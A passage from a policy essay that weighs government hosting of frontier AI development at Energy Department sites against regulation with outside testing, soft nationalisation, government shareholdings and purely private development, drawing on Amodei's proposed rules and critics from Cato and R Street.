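The executive branch is not always united, however. While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, the Energy Department accepted the company's help with the Genesis Mission. The Cairo Review also cites reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A tenant of the Energy Department might therefore have some protection in a dispute with the Pentagon, but probably not in one with the president.

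### Would hosting slow the race?

AI companies have commercial reasons to move faster than they think is safe. A host could counter this if it decided when each tenant could start training, or if the companies agreed to develop one model together. Either would require full development on the site. The lower levels of hosting would probably speed up the competition, because a land lease gives a company electricity and space sooner than it could otherwise get them.

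Hosting could also make China more suspicious. The Cairo Review argues that if American officials treat AI mainly as an advantage to keep from China, Beijing will see every tie between an American company and its government as part of a plan to contain it. Moving OpenAI's researchers into a nuclear weapons laboratory would look like strong evidence of such a plan. Renting OpenAI land at a disused uranium plant would be weaker evidence, though the Energy Department has already called AI its second Manhattan Project.

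A country can misjudge a race, as the United States did during the first Manhattan Project. American leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a rapid programme in June 1942, because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Today the United States does have a competitor, since Chinese companies openly publish capable models, but it could still misjudge how fast China is moving or how China would respond to a government project.

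A hosted project might also make an agreement between the United States and China easier. If most frontier development took place at a few known sites, inspectors from both countries would have fewer places to check. But this only helps if both countries want an agreement, and it would be awkward to invite a rival state's inspectors into a secure laboratory.

### Where nuclear comparisons mislead

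Nuclear comparisons have strongly influenced this debate. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for advanced AI, and others have proposed AI versions of nuclear treaties and inspectors. Gibbons thinks three parts of the comparison need more scrutiny: who has the authority to act, what safety means and the idea of a new Manhattan Project.

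She finds the comparison with nuclear weapons helpful up to a point on the question of authority, because in both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and some members of Congress want to limit it. The same concern applies to a hosting agreement that only moves the decision to release a model from one chief executive to one official. A board or a court could at least divide the responsibility.

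The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because AI models cause harm differently. A nuclear weapon does damage when a government uses it, whereas a released AI model can do damage through millions of users whom neither its developer nor the government controls. A laboratory modelled on Los Alamos would control how a company builds and stores a model, but much of the danger could begin when the model leaves the site, and an agreement that covered only training would not address it.

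The historian Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, objects to such comparisons for a different reason. He thinks people choose historical examples that are secretly comforting. The nuclear arms race, for instance, ended without a nuclear war, so comparing AI to it suggests that things will probably turn out well again. His warning is also useful for comparisons with the Manhattan Project, which is famous largely because it worked.

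These criticisms mainly apply to full development and the larger national projects. A company that leases land from the Energy Department can justify the lease by its price and power supply, without comparing AI to the atomic bomb.

### What could the government do instead?

Hosting is one of several ways for a government to influence frontier AI. The table compares it with four others.

| Approach | Whose work it covers | Does Congress need to act? | Can officials see unreleased models? |
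|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Tenants and partners | Mostly to pay for computers and staff | Only if the agreement allows it |
| Regulation with outside testing | Every frontier developer | Yes, for mandatory rules | Yes |
| Contracts and emergency powers | Mainly companies that supply the government | Often not | Sometimes |
| Government shares | Companies in which it owns shares | Yes, for a compulsory transfer | Possibly, through a seat on the board |
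| Private development | Nobody's, beyond existing law | No | Only if the company agrees |

### Regulation and outside testing

Amodei published the most detailed recent plan for regulation on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and he believes it can be safe. He proposes a law based on five principles:

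- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing.** The government, or organisations it licensed, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It could block a release, or even training, if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as its employees.
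- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before it could help to develop the next one.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI advanced across the whole industry.

Anthropic already follows some of this voluntarily. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the company waits 14 days after training a model before letting it work on improving future models, and that it has delayed its next training run from November to January to improve security and safety. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

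The plan would give the government most of the control that supporters of hosting want, wherever a company keeps its computers. This broad reach is a big advantage, because Amodei argues that even one company ignoring the rules could endanger the public. Hosting could cover every company only if all of them moved to government sites. But a law would not provide electricity or protect a model from foreign spies, so a law and hosting could work well together. Evaluators could have offices at a hosted site and the same access they would have elsewhere.

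In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was already sceptical of Amodei's first essay on the subject, from September. Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf did not want someone with so much power to help decide how fast the industry should go. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. But a rule that slows every company could help the leader stay ahead, so Congress should consider whose interests each detail of the rule would serve.

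Political support for AI regulation is uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and want to pass an AI law, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects Trump to veto it. A land lease needs no new law, which may be why the department's data centre projects have moved faster than regulation.

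Officials could also abuse the power to block training. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. After Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon, such a process seems essential for any hosting agreement that lets officials stop a training run.

### Soft nationalisation

A government can gain a lot of influence over companies without owning them or their computers. People often call this soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review describes three stages:

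1. **Visibility.** Companies report what they are training and let officials evaluate it.
2. **Conditional permission.** Officials have a say over some releases, the security of model weights and who can use the riskiest abilities.
3. **Operational integration.** Companies develop some models for secret government work, depend on defence contracts and use secure facilities for selected models.

The United States began the first stage in 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require reports on powerful models. In June 2026 Trump issued an order creating a voluntary 30-day period in which officials can examine a model before release. The order rejected compulsory licensing, but AI executives reportedly believe the government expects early access whether or not the law requires it.

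Full development at a government site would belong to the third stage. The Cairo Review describes several events that could push the government further, such as a model with dangerous new abilities, a training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on AI or a Chinese breakthrough. It calls an outright takeover unlikely without a crisis, partly because the government would have to settle difficult questions about compensation and intellectual property.

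One clear advantage of hosting over soft nationalisation is that both sides agree on the terms beforehand. In the Fable 5 dispute, by contrast, officials, intelligence agencies, Anthropic and its cloud provider seem to have improvised. A written agreement could specify who may delay a release, on what evidence and for how long.

But officials could still use purchasing decisions, export controls or the Defense Production Act against a tenant, and could threaten to do so when the lease came up for renewal. Hosting therefore replaces improvised pressure only if the government accepts limits on how it treats its tenants. This applies at all four levels, though a company that only supplies a finished model has the least to lose.

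### Government shares in AI companies

In June 2026 politicians from both parties were discussing public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest ones, payable in shares. The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful. Trump suggested a "partnership" in which the public would receive pieces of the companies, but gave few details. His administration had already acquired shares in more than twenty companies in various industries, according to Huddleston and DeHaven.

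Government shares in AI companies would give the public some of the profits, which hosting would not. If the companies become enormously valuable, that share of the profits could matter far more than rent from a data centre. But shares would not provide secure buildings or computers, and a board member normally sees much less of a company's research than an inspector at the site would.

Huddleston and DeHaven think Sanders's plan is probably unconstitutional, because the government may not take private property without fair compensation, whatever it calls the transfer. They also see a problem with voluntary deals, because a company that needs permits, contracts and regulatory approval can't easily refuse a government offer.

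They also object that the government would be regulating companies in which it owned shares. It might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the shares' value, or buy from those companies even when a competitor had a better product. R Street gives the example of U.S. Steel, where the administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

As a landlord, the government has a weaker form of the same conflict. It wants its tenant to keep paying rent, but it doesn't gain or lose billions of dollars when the tenant's share price moves. The government might be tempted to take shares in return for land or computing, which would make the conflict much stronger. A company considering any level of hosting would be wise to ask whether the government expects shares.

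### Leaving development private

R Street and the two Cato analysts think the government should do none of this. They argue that nobody can know which companies or methods will succeed, and that the way to find out is to let many people try in the market. Huddleston and DeHaven compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996. If the government had backed the leading internet companies of the time, it might have invested in Yahoo and made it harder for later companies to compete.

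Critics also worry about free speech. If the government owned part of an AI company, officials could influence its models' answers about politics or gain access to users' questions. R Street thinks state control would make American AI more like China's and give up the competition that put the United States ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has warned that nationalisation would speed up a merger of corporate and government power.

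These arguments are much stronger against state ownership than against hosting. A company that leases public land still decides what its models say and still competes with other companies. Huddleston and DeHaven themselves want more electricity, faster permits and better locations for data centres, and the Energy Department's land projects could provide all three. Huddleston and DeHaven would have more reason to object if the government subsidised a favoured tenant, or if a company needed official approval to train its model at a government site.

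The government paid for the early internet, and private companies later built their businesses on it, so this history is also less one-sided than the free-market argument suggests. It is a better argument for public research and shared computers than for government control over products.

The main weakness of leaving AI to the market is that a company does not bear the full cost of a disaster. If someone used a model to cause an epidemic, the damage could easily exceed everything its developer owned. Huddleston and DeHaven would deal with specific harms through existing laws and targeted new rules. This works well for fraud or invasions of privacy, where courts can compensate the victims afterwards. It works less well for catastrophes that have to be prevented, which are the strongest argument for letting officials see unreleased models.
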